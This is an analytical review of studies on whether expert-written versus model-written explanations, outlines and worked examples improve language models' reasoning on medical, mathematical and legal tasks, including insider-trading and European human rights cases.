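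An explanation's correctness matters more when every question follows the same rules. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) had four models explain questions they had first got wrong, either defending their wrong answer or explaining the correct one. On Boolean expressions, where the model must work out whether a string of "and", "or" and "not" is true, explaining the correct answer raised average accuracy by 17.7 points. On commonsense questions it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. A false explanation of "not" can mislead the model on every later question, while a mistake about one everyday situation has little bearing on the next.

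### Length, detail, vocabulary and format

Zhao and colleagues compared the two kinds of MedMCQA explanation but did not match them on any feature. The two kinds were only about 15% similar, whether measured by shared wording or by shared medical terms. GPT-3.5's explanations also varied less in length. Any of these differences could have affected its score.

Length alone is an unlikely cause. Dhaini and colleagues found no clear relation between the length of explanations and how much they helped. On e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the human explanations averaged 11 words and the models' own averaged 49 to 77, but the average score was 72.6% with the human explanations and 71.1% with the models' own. Detail is harder to rule out, because a short explanation that includes the diagnosis can be more detailed than a long, repetitive one. None of these studies varied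 detail while keeping everything else the same.

The format of an explanation can matter a great deal. Dhaini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, explain the same kind of examples both in three one-sentence steps and in short free-form explanations like those a human annotator might write. When the model had to pick the sarcastic sentence from a pair, it scored 51.2% with the three-step explanations and 80.5% with the free-form ones. This difference was far larger than any that Zhao and colleagues found between human-written and model-written explanations. However, the instructions for answering also differed, and the three-step version told the model to state its answer before its explanation. On the other five tests, scores with the two formats were within about 2 points of each other.

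This also complicates the main finding of Dhaini and colleagues, which conflicts with that of Zhao and colleagues. On commonsense questions, the four models averaged 75.3% with their own explanations, 77.3% with human ones, 79.9% with GPT-4o-mini's and 79.1% with examples that had no explanations. Self-explanations usually did worse on the other tests too. But these explanations were all in the three-step format and covered questions that the models had failed without help. A model may explain such questions badly even when given the answer. The experiment is good evidence that self-written explanations are not automatically better, but not that models write worse explanations than people when both use the same format.

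Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Example, but the Process*, propose another reason why model-invented examples might help. They asked models to make up and solve a related problem, then solve the test problem in the same response. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 57.9% on GSM8K this way and 48.8% when it solved the problem directly. When the researchers moved the same invented problem and solution into a new prompt as a worked example, the model scored only 49.1%. They conclude that the benefit comes from creating the problem rather than from the finished example. This effect cannot explain the gains from Self-Explain or Medprompt, because both use examples written beforehand. All three scores are suspiciously low, given that the older GPT-4 reached 92% in Li and colleagues' experiments. The prompts may have discouraged the model from writing out its working.

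### Own examples, human examples and a stronger model's

Chung and colleagues compared examples written by three different authors on number theory problems from MATH. The table shows Qwen3-8B's percentage of correct answers, averaged over five random orders of the examples.

| Number of examples | Human-written solutions | Solutions by Qwen3-14B | Its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83.5 | 86.3 | 83.6 |
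| 32 | 85.2 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| 64 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 91.1 |
| 128 | 86.9 | 81.2 | 88.5 |

The stronger model's solutions worked best in prompts of 16 or 32 examples, which are closer to the usual handful. Qwen3-8B's own solutions worked best in longer prompts, but they never beat the human-written ones by more than about 3 points, and with 540 test questions a gap of up to 4 points could be chance. Chung and colleagues say that the advantage of self-written examples shrinks as models get stronger, but in these repeated runs it was larger for Qwen3-14B than for Qwen3-8B, at 3.0 to 4.5 points.

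The gap was much wider for a weaker model. Llama-3.1-8B solved 23.6% of geometry problems with 16 human-written solutions and 35.6% with 16 of its own, even though Chung and colleagues had deliberately chosen model solutions that ended in wrong answers. This suggests that correct human reasoning can be a poor example for a particular model, and it is stronger evidence than the small gaps Zhao and colleagues found. It does not show whether the wording, the size of the steps or the layout made the human solutions less helpful.

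### Separating wording from content

A cleaner experiment would vary wording and content separately. The answering model would reword the expert's explanations without changing their content, and the expert would do the same with the model's. The two original sets and the two reworded sets would all cover the same questions, with equal length and the same answer format. If the benefit comes from familiar wording, the expert's explanations should work better once the model has reworded them. If it comes from better content, the model's explanations should keep their advantage after the expert rewords them. Another set, reworded by a different model, would show whether the wording has to be the answering model's own or whether any model's wording works as well.

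None of the prompting studies above did this, but Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) came close in a training study, *Shape of Thought*. They trained small models on human-written solutions, on the same solutions reworded by Google's Gemma-2-27B, and on solutions that Gemma-2-27B wrote itself. They told Gemma to keep the reworded solutions correct and add no new details. The table gives each model's highest accuracy during training, on 500 MATH problems or 200 programming tasks.

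| Training solutions | Gemma 2B, MATH | Gemma 9B, MATH | Gemma 2B, code | Llama 8B, code | Qwen 1.5B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 17 | 30 | 22 | 40 | 28 |
| Human-written, reworded by a model | 20 | 37 | 28 | 45 | 46 |
| Model-written, right answer | 23 | 34 | 29 | 49 | 47 |
| Model-written, wrong answer | 19 | 32 | 26 | 43 | 45 |

Rewording closed at least half the gap between human-written and correct model-written solutions in every column, and Gemma 9B did best with reworded human solutions. This is the best evidence here that wording matters separately from content. However, several of the differences are small for tests of this size, and a large model may improve the argument itself even when told only to rephrase it. Training on hundreds or thousands of solutions also changes a model's parameters, which five examples in a prompt do not.

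The results fit a broader form of the hypothesis, in which a model learns well from any model's writing and not just its own. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) had already proposed this, using perplexity to measure how familiar a text is to a model. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens in the text, and a value of 4 is equivalent to choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. In Chandra and colleagues' MATH experiment, rewording lowered the perplexity of the human solutions only from 3.996 to 3.873, which seems too little to explain the gains. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) argues that perplexity is a poor measure of familiarity because it ignores other ways the model might have said the same thing.

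*ExPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning study, came closer to Self-Explain by giving models the right answer and training them on their own explanations of it. Training on expert-written reasoning sometimes gave worse results.

Familiar text does not make up for bad reasoning, however. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B write solutions full of invented formulas and false statements. At the start of training, Gemma 2B predicted these almost as easily as the correct model-written solutions, and much more easily than the human ones. After training on them, it solved only 8% of the MATH problems, less than half its score after training on human solutions. The ordinary wrong-answer solutions did less damage, probably because many were sound apart from a small mistake. The researchers read ten of them and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten solutions with right answers and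 found that four were fundamentally flawed.

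## Insider trading cases: an expert outline against the model's own plan

An expert can use an outline to supply a method without writing solved examples. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared an outline by legal experts with an instruction that tells the model to plan the analysis itself in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*. Their cases are Chinese decisions on insider trading, which means buying or selling a company's shares while knowing something important about the company that is not yet public.

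They conclude that the models' own plans work better than the experts' outline. But the outline raised the grades of some models by 20 or 30 points and lowered those of others by as much.

### The cases and the answer key

The dataset, MSLR (multi-step legal reasoning), contains 1,389 documents that China's securities regulator, supreme court and national prosecution service issued between 2005 and 2024. The documents average about 2,500 Chinese characters. A professor, two doctoral candidates and four master's students from Shanghai Jiao Tong University designed a form for recording the reasoning in each decision. They based it on IRAC (Issue, Rule, Application, Conclusion), the order of analysis that law schools teach.

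The form has 43 fields, which Yu and colleagues describe as 43 intermediate steps of reasoning, but only some of them record steps in an argument, such as when the inside information took shape, how the person learned of it and which legal provisions applied. Others hold the document's title, reference number and full text. The shorter list of 25 fields for scoring still includes the person's gender and year of birth.

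The students filled in the forms for more than 900 cases by hand. Two students worked independently on each case, and a third settled any differences. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose Chinese model, then drafted further forms, and legal experts checked every item. If it drafted all the remaining forms, about a third of the answer key is model-drafted text that experts checked. DeepSeek-V3 is also one of the 19 models the researchers tested.

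*TeamGym* (2026), which tests how teams of AI agents make decisions, later reused the documents. Only 613 of them identified a single target party, contained the source material the test needed and included a final judgment. Some of the others presumably concern several people, although the form that Yu and colleagues print has space for only one person.

### The three prompts

Each prompt casts the model as a seasoned legal expert, describes the task and ends with the facts of the case. The plain prompt contains nothing else, but its task description includes a request for "a complete chain of reasoning with final conclusions", so it is less plain than the plain prompts in the medical and mathematical studies. Because all three prompts call for written reasoning, the experiment can be used to compare ways of organising that reasoning, but not to measure how much writing it out helps.

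The second prompt adds the experts' outline, which tells the model to work through six stages:

1. How the inside information came into being.
2. How the person became aware of it.
3. What trades the person made.
4. What the illegal gains were.
5. How the law applies.
6. What the penalty should be.

The experts contributed only these headings to the prompt. Unlike the outline for the painting dispute, the headings contain no law, and they don't explain how to calculate a gain or establish that somebody knew something. The outline also puts the law fifth, although the model needs a legal definition at the first stage to decide whether the information counts as inside information.

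The third prompt contains instructions but no reasoning text. The model must "autonomously construct a legal reasoning path based on the case facts", choose the most logical order, and then strictly follow its own plan.

The second and third prompts therefore differ in when the plan is written as well as who writes it. The experts wrote one outline for all 1,389 cases, while the model writes a new plan for each case after reading the facts. Any advantage of the model's plans may come from being tailored to each case.

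### How the scores work

The first measure, IRAC Recall, is the share of fields in the answer key that the model's analysis matches, averaged over all cases:

IRAC Recall = (1/N) Σ Oᵢ/Rᵢ

Here N is the number of cases, Rᵢ is the number of reasoning fields in the key for case i, and Oᵢ is the number of those fields that the model matches. Names, dates and amounts must match exactly. Descriptions match if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6.

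In an invented case, Ms Lin, an accountant, hears at a meeting that her company is planning a merger. She buys shares on 5 March, the company announces the merger on 20 March, and she sells on 2 April at a profit of 200,000 yuan. The regulator confiscates the profit and fines her three times that amount, 600,000 yuan. The answer key has ten fields: the content of the information, the date of the announcement, her job, how she learned of the plan, the dates of her first and last trades, her profit, the legal provisions, the multiplier of the fine and its amount. A model gets the first eight right but writes only that the fine should be between one and five times the profit, so it scores 80%. If it scores 60% on a second case, its recall over the two cases is 70%.

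Real models have the same difficulty with fines. In the case that Yu and colleagues print in full, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, twice recommended a fine of one to five times the gain. A careful lawyer may not be able to say more before the regulator has decided, but the range matches neither a specific multiplier nor a specific amount. No model reached 75% recall, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that the models' reasoning departs from legal practice. But some of the shortfall may come from fields that nobody could work out from the facts.

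Recall also does not penalize false statements. If the analysis of Ms Lin's case included an invented statute and a second meeting that never happened, it would still score 80%.

The second measure does take such errors into account. A model judge gives each analysis an A (1 point) if it is complete and rigorous, a B (0.5) if it is reasonable but has gaps, or a C (0) if it is illogical, badly incomplete or legally wrong. The grade is the average across cases. The judge is told to give an A only to analyses that cover all six stages of the experts' outline, so a model that never worked out Ms Lin's profit should get a B. If it got an A, a B and a C on three other cases, its grade would be (0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or 50%.

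### What the outline did to 19 models

The table shows each model's scores with the plain prompt and the change in points when Yu and colleagues added the experts' outline. The legal models are general models trained further on legal texts. The "distilled" models are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

| Model | Recall, plain | Change with outline | Grade, plain | Change with outline |
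|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General** | | | | |
| Llama3-8B-Chinese | 46.8 | +7.2 | 29.6 | +30.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 50.8 | +6.2 | 52.4 | +18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.8 | +0.9 | 65.7 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.3 | −3.2 | 68.5 | −10.8 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 53.5 | +5.4 | 58.1 | +21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.7 | −3.4 | 80.0 | −11.9 |
| GPT-4 | 64.0 | +2.5 | 61.1 | +9.9 |
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | +5.7 | 68.5 | +20.5 |
| **Legal** | | | | |
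| AIE-51-8-law | 39.4 | +0.2 | 14.9 | +6.8 |
| CleverLaw | 41.9 | +1.6 | 40.2 | +3.4 |
| Law-Justice | 39.8 | +1.2 | 32.1 | +10.6 |
| Lawyer-LLM | 45.9 | +6.7 | 27.7 | +37.5 |
| **Reasoning** | | | | |
| R1 distilled, Qwen 1.5B | 43.4 | +0.9 | 35.8 | +8.5 |
| R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | 47.7 | +1.2 | 58.1 | −17.3 |
| R1 distilled, Llama 70B | 51.7 | −1.7 | 73.5 | −20.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.7 | −10.2 | 93.7 | −33.8 |
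| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.8 | −7.2 | 94.8 | −32.1 |
| o1-mini | 72.5 | −2.4 | 69.7 | −14.2 |
| o3-mini | 63.6 | +3.8 | 82.9 | +1.7 |

All four legal models improved in both recall and grades. Six of the eight general models had better recall, and five of those six also got better grades. Of the seven reasoning models, four had worse recall and five got worse grades.

The contrast is sharpest between GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model, and the two reasoning models, QwQ-32B (from Alibaba) and DeepSeek-R1. R1's grade was 26 points above GPT-4o's with the plain prompt and 26 points below it with the outline. Recall changed less, but in the same directions. If recall covers all 25 scoring fields, the outline led GPT-4o to match about one and a half more fields per case and QwQ-32B about two and a half fewer. QwQ-32B's grade fell by 33.8 points, equivalent to two in three of its analyses dropping by one letter.

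OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini is an exception because it gained on both measures, though its 1.7-point gain in grade could be due to chance. Grades lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation across cases is at most 0.5. With 1,389 cases, the standard error of an average grade is at most 1.3 points, and two equally good prompts could differ by up to about 3.7 points in 95% of tests. The changes in grade for CleverLaw and Qwen2.5-7B are also within this limit. Most of the others are far too large to be due to chance.

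A model's score without the outline predicts the outline's effect slightly better than its type (reasoning or general) does. The outline raised the grades of nine of the ten models that scored below 62% without it, and lowered those of seven of the nine that scored above 65%. Recall followed a similar pattern. It rose for ten of the 11 models that started below 60% and fell for five of the eight that started above. Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the stronger general models, each lost more than 10 points in grade, while the smallest reasoning model, which had a poor grade without the outline, gained 8.5.

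Part of this pattern is unavoidable because a model with a grade of 95% has almost no room to improve, but that cannot explain a fall of 30 points. The improvements are easier to understand. A weak model may omit the gains or the penalty, and six headings would prompt it to discuss them. A strong model already covers most of the stages, so the headings help it less.

### The models' own plans

Yu and colleagues say that the own-plan prompt gives better reasoning and coherence than the experts' outline. They show this result in a chart of the two prompts but give no figures in the text. They do not say whether the own-plan prompt also beats the plain prompt, although the judge graded the output of all three prompts for every case.

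If the outline harmed a model, the model's own plan should be compared with the plain prompt, because it could beat the outline and still do worse than adding nothing. QwQ-32B's grade was 93.7% with the plain prompt and 59.9% with the outline. If it had scored 80% with its own plan, that would be 20 points better than the outline but 14 points worse than the plain prompt. Beating the outline would mean much more for GPT-4o, because the outline had already raised its grade to 89.0%. Any plan of its own that did better would also have beaten the plain prompt by more than 20 points.

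The study therefore gives users of QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1 good reason to leave out this outline. It gives them no reason to add the own-plan instruction, which may change little because reasoning models tend to plan anyway.

Legal experts also examined the plans written by three of the models. The plans varied in order and structure but consistently covered seven core legal elements. The experts' outline has six stages, so the plans probably contained much of the same content. If so, the advantage of the models' plans came from how they arranged this content or fitted it to the case, not from knowledge the experts lacked.

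Yu and colleagues offer two explanations from research on how neural networks work internally, and neither is convincing. The first is the "Hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one part. Yu and colleagues didn't disable any part of the model, and the finding has little bearing on a choice between legal arguments. The second is that models process information in parallel, while an outline makes them proceed in sequence. But the third prompt also tells the model to choose a sequence and follow it strictly.

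### Does the outline interfere with reasoning?

Yu and colleagues suggest that the experts' outline led to losses because it interfered with a reasoning model's own way of working through a case. They think the outline forces the model into a structure that doesn't suit it, and the model then applies the wrong provisions and makes things up. They base this explanation on legal experts' reading of the outputs, and they present one case in detail.

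In that case, Qu, an official at a Shenzhen company, learned of another company's unpublished plans for two factory buildings. He bought 83,700 of its shares on 11 December 2007, a week before the news came out, and sold them the following March. DeepSeek-R1 got an A for its analysis with the plain prompt and a C with the outline. With both prompts, it concluded that Qu committed insider trading and recommended confiscating his gains, fining him one to five times that amount and banning him from the market.

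The most serious difference is that R1 cited the 2005 Securities Law, which was in force when Qu traded, with the plain prompt, but articles from the 2019 version with the outline. With the outline, it also wrote that Qu's trading departed from his account's earlier history, which the legal experts considered a new point without a conclusive judgment.

Citing a law that did not exist yet is a bad mistake, and a C seems fair. However, the outline includes no statute or year, and R1 analysed the case only once with each prompt, so it might sometimes cite the 2019 law with the plain prompt too. Showing that the outline causes such mistakes would require counting them under each prompt across many cases, and Yu and colleagues report no such count.

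The experts' assessment of the two analyses also has problems. They fault the outline version for leaving out the early stage of the information's formation, but that version dates that stage to 27 March 2007. They also note that the plain version doesn't calculate the illegal gains. Under the judge's instructions, that omission should have ruled out the A it received.

A simpler explanation is that R1 may have treated the outline as a complete list of what to cover. With the plain prompt, R1 wrote a separate section assessing the evidence, including the meeting records and the account information. With the outline, which has no stage for evidence, it wrote no such section. If this explanation is right, a better outline would fix the problem, whereas any outline would do harm if outside structure itself disrupts the model.

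Interference with trained reasoning also explains the results of only some of the models. It doesn't explain the losses of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, or why o3-mini gained recall. A broader version, in which an outline does harm whenever it replaces a better plan the model would have made, would account for the losses of those two general models. It still wouldn't explain why GPT-4o gained 20.5 points while Qwen2.5-72B lost 10.8, since both had the same grade with the plain prompt.

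### A judge with the experts' marking scheme

Both measures should favour the experts' outline. The experts designed the form behind IRAC Recall, and its fields largely follow the outline's stages. The judge's instructions list the same six stages, so the second prompt comes close to giving the model the marking scheme. This advantage could account for some of the gains among weaker models. It also makes the losses among stronger models more striking, because they did worse despite it.

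Other features of the judging could have worked against the outline. The judge saw the three analyses of a case together, in a fixed order, and graded them all at once. Each was labelled as the standard analysis, the one following the human-designed prompt or the one following the model's own plan. A bias towards the first text, or against one of the labels, could easily have affected every case.

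The main text names DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, while the appendix names DeepSeek-V3. Both models were also among those being graded. With the plain prompt, R1 and GPT-4o had almost the same recall, but R1's grade was much higher. That may reflect better reasoning, which recall doesn't measure. If R1 was the judge, it may also have graded analyses higher when they were organised in its own way. The outline would then lower R1's grade by changing the organisation, even if the analysis was equally sound. But R1's recall, which doesn't depend on the judge, also fell by 7.2 points with the outline, so the judge's bias can't fully explain the outline's effect.

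A check against human graders addresses some of these doubts. Yu and colleagues had legal experts independently grade 380 analyses, 20 from each model, and the experts agreed with R1's letter grade on 88% of them. This is a good result for legal work. On Scale AI's *PRBench Legal*, a set of professional questions in law and finance, another model judge agreed with experts 80.2% of the time and two experts agreed with each other 79.6% of the time, although both figures are for individual criteria instead of whole answers.

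The 88% agreement between the experts and R1 also limits how much the judge could have distorted the overall results. If they differed by one letter on the other 12%, always in the same direction, the average grade would shift by only 6 points. But Yu and colleagues do not say how many of the 380 analyses came from each prompt, so the disagreements could be concentrated in one of them. Twenty analyses per model are also too few to confirm the change for any single model. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, a study of European Court of Human Rights cases, human graders were stricter than model judges. A similar gap here would not affect the comparison between prompts if it were the same for every prompt.

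### One outline in one field of law

Each model analysed each case once per prompt, which does little harm to the averages with so many cases. Yu and colleagues also tested only one expert outline, in one wording, and this is a bigger problem. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, choosing between four wordings of one instruction changed scores by about 2 points, and a different set of headings could easily matter more. It would also have helped to test one model-written outline on every case, because that outline would have differed from the experts' only in who wrote it.

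An outline of six headings is also close to the least that experts could offer. The same team had hundreds of completed forms showing how real decisions went from facts to penalty. Adding one solved case to the prompt moderately raised both recall and grades. This gain deserved more attention than it got, because other researchers have found that worked examples can lower the scores of reasoning models. It suggests that expert material can help with these cases when it shows the model how to carry out the analysis.

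Insider trading cases also suit a model that makes its own plan, because the decisions tend to follow the same pattern and a strong model can work out most of the expert outline from the facts. An expert's structure might help more in a field with less predictable cases. In *LexChain*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese tort cases, which concern civil wrongs such as negligence. Adding an explicit chain of legal reasoning to either prompts or training significantly improved the models' analysis.

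## Legal method in prompts, from bar exam questions to human rights cases

The insider trading outline fits only one kind of case, but it is based on IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion), a law school method that suits any dispute. If naming these four stages in a prompt made a model reason better, one outline could serve every legal question, and nobody would have to commission a new one for each field.

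### IRAC on the Japanese bar exam

In *Legal Prompting*, Yu, Quartey and Schilder (2022) tested this idea on Japanese bar exam questions from COLIEE, an annual competition in legal text processing. Each question comes with the relevant articles of the Civil Code, and the model must decide whether a statement follows from them. In one question, the article requires a family court to end a person's "assistance", a form of guardianship, if the grounds for it no longer exist and the person or certain others ask. The statement is that the court may do this without anybody asking, so the correct answer is no.

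The legal prompts contained an instruction to follow a "legal reasoning approach" and a one-line list of its stages, but no explanation of the law or how to apply it. With the best of these prompts, text-davinci-002 answered 66 of the 81 questions in the 2021 test correctly, 15 more than with "Let's think step by step". On the 109 questions in the 2022 test, the lead was only four.

In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Prompt Engineering for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2023), Yu, Quartey and Schilder repeated the tests with a newer model, text-davinci-003. They tried nine outlines from a list of acronyms that law teachers use. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for IRAC, for the outline that did best in each year, and for two sets of eight worked examples.

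| Prompt | 2021 test | 2022 test | Right answers, both years (of 190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 72.8 | 75.2 | 141 |
| IRAC | 75.3 | 70.6 | 138 |
| Topic, rule, explanation, analysis, counterarguments, conclusion | 80.2 | 71.6 | 143 |
| Topic, rule, issues, analysis, conclusion | 77.8 | 74.3 | 144 |
| Examples from an exam preparation site | 76.5 | 76.1 | 145 |
| Examples from the competition's training questions | 76.5 | 78.9 | 148 |

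All nine outlines beat "Let's think step by step" on the 2021 questions but lost to it on the 2022 questions. Over the two years combined, IRAC did slightly worse than the generic sentence. Chance could explain every gap in the table, because two equally good prompts could easily differ by 10 questions on tests this small. Choosing the best of nine outlines after seeing the results also makes that outline look better than it is. Seven of the nine had exactly the same score in 2021, which suggests that the choice of stages in the prompt made little difference.

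The outlines also helped the newer model less. On the 2021 questions, it got 59 right when simply asked for steps, compared with 51 for the older model. The best score with a legal outline was 65 for the newer model and 66 for the older one.

The comparison may be unfair to the outlines, however, because the model may have answered before using them. "Let's think step by step" used two calls, so the model wrote its reasoning first and its answer second. The legal prompts used one call and ended with "True or False?". In the IRAC example that Yu, Quartey and Schilder print, the model writes "False" and then explains itself. The statement it was judging says that a person who owes someone compensation for an injury is barred from cancelling that debt against money the injured person owes them. The model's explanation concludes that the person is barred, so the answer should have been "True".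 An outline can hardly improve an answer that the model gives before it starts the analysis. *Chain Of Reference prompting helps LLM to think like a lawyer* describes a way to avoid this, in which the model breaks the question down under headings such as issue, rule and application in a first call and answers it in a second.

The worked examples did slightly better than any outline over the two years. Those from the exam preparation site included short explanations, which Google had translated from Japanese. Examples drawn from the competition's training questions, which come with articles and answers but no explanations, did at least as well. As with the clinicians' examples in the Medprompt study, there is no sign that human-written reasoning helped more than answers alone.

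Yu, Quartey and Schilder also trained GPT-3.5 on the competition's questions. It scored 76.5% on the 2021 test after training on the correct answers alone, 71.6% when they added the sentence of the statute most similar to each statement, and 66.7% when they trained it on explanations it had written itself. They had given the model the correct answer each time and asked it to explain why it was correct, so checking answers would not have caught a bad explanation. The researchers suspect that inaccurate explanations lowered the score. They did not train the model on lawyers' explanations, so the result is a reason for caution about unchecked model-written text but does not show whether expert text would have done better.

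### Law students' analyses as worked examples

The bar exam tests scored only the final answer. In *Can ChatGPT Perform Reasoning Using the IRAC Method in Analyzing Legal Scenarios*, Kang, Qu and colleagues (2023) also graded the analysis. Senior law students wrote full IRAC analyses of 50 scenarios. Thirty concern whether a child counts as "dependent" under an Australian social security law. The other 20 come from textbooks and exams on Malaysian contract law and cover ten topics.

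The students then graded ChatGPT's analyses of 20 scenarios from each field. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of what the model wrote that was right) with recall (the share of what it should have written that it did write). The highest possible score is 1.

| Added to the prompt | Dependent child | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| The most similar scenario, with a student's analysis | 0.87 | 0.41 |
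| Sub-questions that students wrote for the scenario | 0.54 | 0.49 |

A worked example tripled the score on the dependent child scenarios and barely changed it on the contract ones. The number of answers that were correct and properly explained rose from 0 to 8 out of 20 in the first group and from 2 to 3 in the second. The dependent child scenarios all depend on the same few conditions, such as the child's age and income and who looks after the child, so one solved scenario contains most of the law needed for the next. In the contract group, a solved scenario about an agreement with a minor helps little with one about an exclusion clause.

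The sub-questions helped more with contracts. In one scenario, Anna owes Bob 10,000 ringgit, and her father offers him 2,500 if he forgets the rest. Bob agrees but later demands the balance. In their first sub-question, the students ask whether Bob's promise is supported by consideration (something given in return), which tells the model which legal concept the case depends on. But a student has to work out most of the analysis before writing such questions, so writing them for every new case would be expensive. Kang and colleagues did not test examples or sub-questions written by a model, which would have been much cheaper.

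They also gave ChatGPT growing portions of the students' analysis of the scenario it had to answer. The F1 score for its final answers rose from 0.10 with none of the analysis to 0.89 with all of it except the conclusion. The gain is probably exaggerated, because in an earlier test ChatGPT had scored 0.67 on the dependent child scenarios and 0.44 on the contract ones without help. The model also had very little left to work out once it had everything but the conclusion.

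### Three prompts for freedom of expression cases

The models in these tests date from 2022 and early 2023. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Amogh Raina and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI reasoning model released in March 2026, on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The Court decides whether states have broken the European Convention on Human Rights. All 30 cases concern Article 10, which protects freedom of expression but lets states restrict it under certain conditions.

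GPT-5.4 received the facts of each case, about 5,000 words on average, and a list of the earlier cases the Court had cited. It had to write an assessment of up to 1,000 words and predict whether the Court had found a violation. The plain prompt included an instruction to apply the Court's standards but no description of them.

The second prompt added an outline by the team's legal expert, which follows the Court's usual test:

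1. Did the state interfere with the applicant's freedom of expression? If not, there is no violation.
2. Did the interference have a basis in national law? If not, there is a violation.
3. Did it pursue one of the aims that Article 10 allows, such as national security or protecting someone's reputation? If not, there is a violation.
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society? This requires a pressing social need, the least restrictive measure possible, and relevant and sufficient reasons.

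Unlike the six headings for insider trading, this outline contains law. It also includes instructions for when to stop. In the published prompt, however, the outcomes of the fourth step are reversed, so a necessary restriction counts as a violation and an unnecessary one does not. This may be a misprint. If GPT-5.4 received that version, it probably did not follow the reversed outcomes, since doing so would have turned sound analyses into wrong predictions.

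For the third prompt, GPT-5.4 extracted a step-by-step method from the Court's official guide to Article 10, and this replaced the expert's outline. The new outline has three steps because it combines the expert's second and third questions. It is also much more detailed. Its last step lists many factors, including who was speaking and about whom, whether the statement was fact or opinion, and how severe the punishment was.

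This makes the comparison with the expert's outline fairer than the one in the insider trading study. Neither outline refers to a particular case, and both contain the relevant law, so the model's version has no advantage from being tailored to the facts. But the guide is itself expert work, so the experiment compares two ways of condensing what the Court's lawyers already knew. It can't show what GPT-5.4 would have written without the guide.

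### Fuller analysis, same predictions

Three senior law students with training in the Court's case law rated the assessments for 22 of the cases. They rated how comprehensive each of the four steps was compared with the Court's own reasoning, from 1 to 5, or 0 if the step was missing. They also rated how concise each assessment was. The table shows the averages, along with the number of tokens GPT-5.4 used.

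| | Plain prompt | Expert's outline | Outline from the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps present | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.95 | 4.45 | 4.22 |
| Conciseness | 3.87 | 4.38 | 4.10 |
| Correct predictions (of 22) | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Tokens of hidden reasoning | 1,709 | 2,016 | 3,550 |
| Tokens in the assessment | 1,341 | 963 | 1,230 |

With the expert's outline, GPT-5.4 wrote the most comprehensive and the shortest assessments, but its predictions did not improve. Accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.77, a difference of one case, which is too small to show that the outline made predictions worse.

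None of the prompts clearly beat answering "violation" every time, which would also score 0.77 because the Court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases. Only five cases tested whether GPT-5.4 could recognise a justified restriction. With 22 cases, an accuracy of 0.77 has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, so the test could easily have missed a useful improvement in prediction.

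Raina and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning is essentially unrelated to whether the prediction is right. Across the 60 assessments the students rated, the correlation between the two was 0.08. Assessments with correct predictions averaged 4.27 for comprehensiveness, and those with wrong predictions averaged 4.20. This is good evidence against a strong link, but a weaker one remains possible, because even if all 60 assessments were independent, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.33.

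*Tergek v. Türkiye* shows how a thorough analysis can miss the point that decides a case. A prisoner's family sent him pages printed from the internet, containing physiotherapy exercises for his injured ankle and material for a property management course. The prison withheld them. The Court accepted this as proportionate because printouts can hide messages from outside in a way that published books cannot, and staff could not reasonably check large numbers of them.

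With the expert's outline, GPT-5.4 analysed the lawfulness of the measure at length and wrote that the facts strongly supported finding it unlawful. Under the second step, it should then have found a violation and stopped, but it went on to the next steps. The Court had considered the measure lawful partly because neither side disputed its lawfulness, and GPT-5.4 had no access to their submissions. On the fourth step, GPT-5.4's assessment scored only 2 for comprehensiveness with both the expert's outline and the plain prompt. It had missed the practical problem of checking the printouts.

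The outline included a step for assessing whether the measure was necessary, but it could not specify how much weight to give the prison's workload, and the Court's decision depended on that. Much of the expertise in such a case lies in weighing the considerations, which a short list of steps leaves to the model. GPT-5.4 already included 96% of the steps with the plain prompt. It most often left out lawfulness, which was missing in about a tenth of the cases.

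### How far to trust the ratings

The students rated the assessments on the same four steps that the expert's outline lists. The prompt with that outline also required four paragraphs titled with the steps, which made each step easy to find. The judge's marking scheme in the insider trading study also matched the experts' outline, but the scheme here is better justified because the Court's own judgments follow these steps.

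Part of the expert outline's advantage over the plain prompt comes from leaving nothing out. If 4% of the plain prompt's steps are missing and score 0, its average for the steps that were present is about 4.1 instead of 3.95. That accounts for roughly a third of the 0.50-point gap. The rest comes from better handling of steps that GPT-5.4 would have included anyway.

The gap of 0.23 between the two outlines is harder to interpret. GPT-5.4's outline put lawfulness and legitimate aim in one step, so a student had to find two of the four elements in a single paragraph. The lower score could be due to this layout rather than the content.

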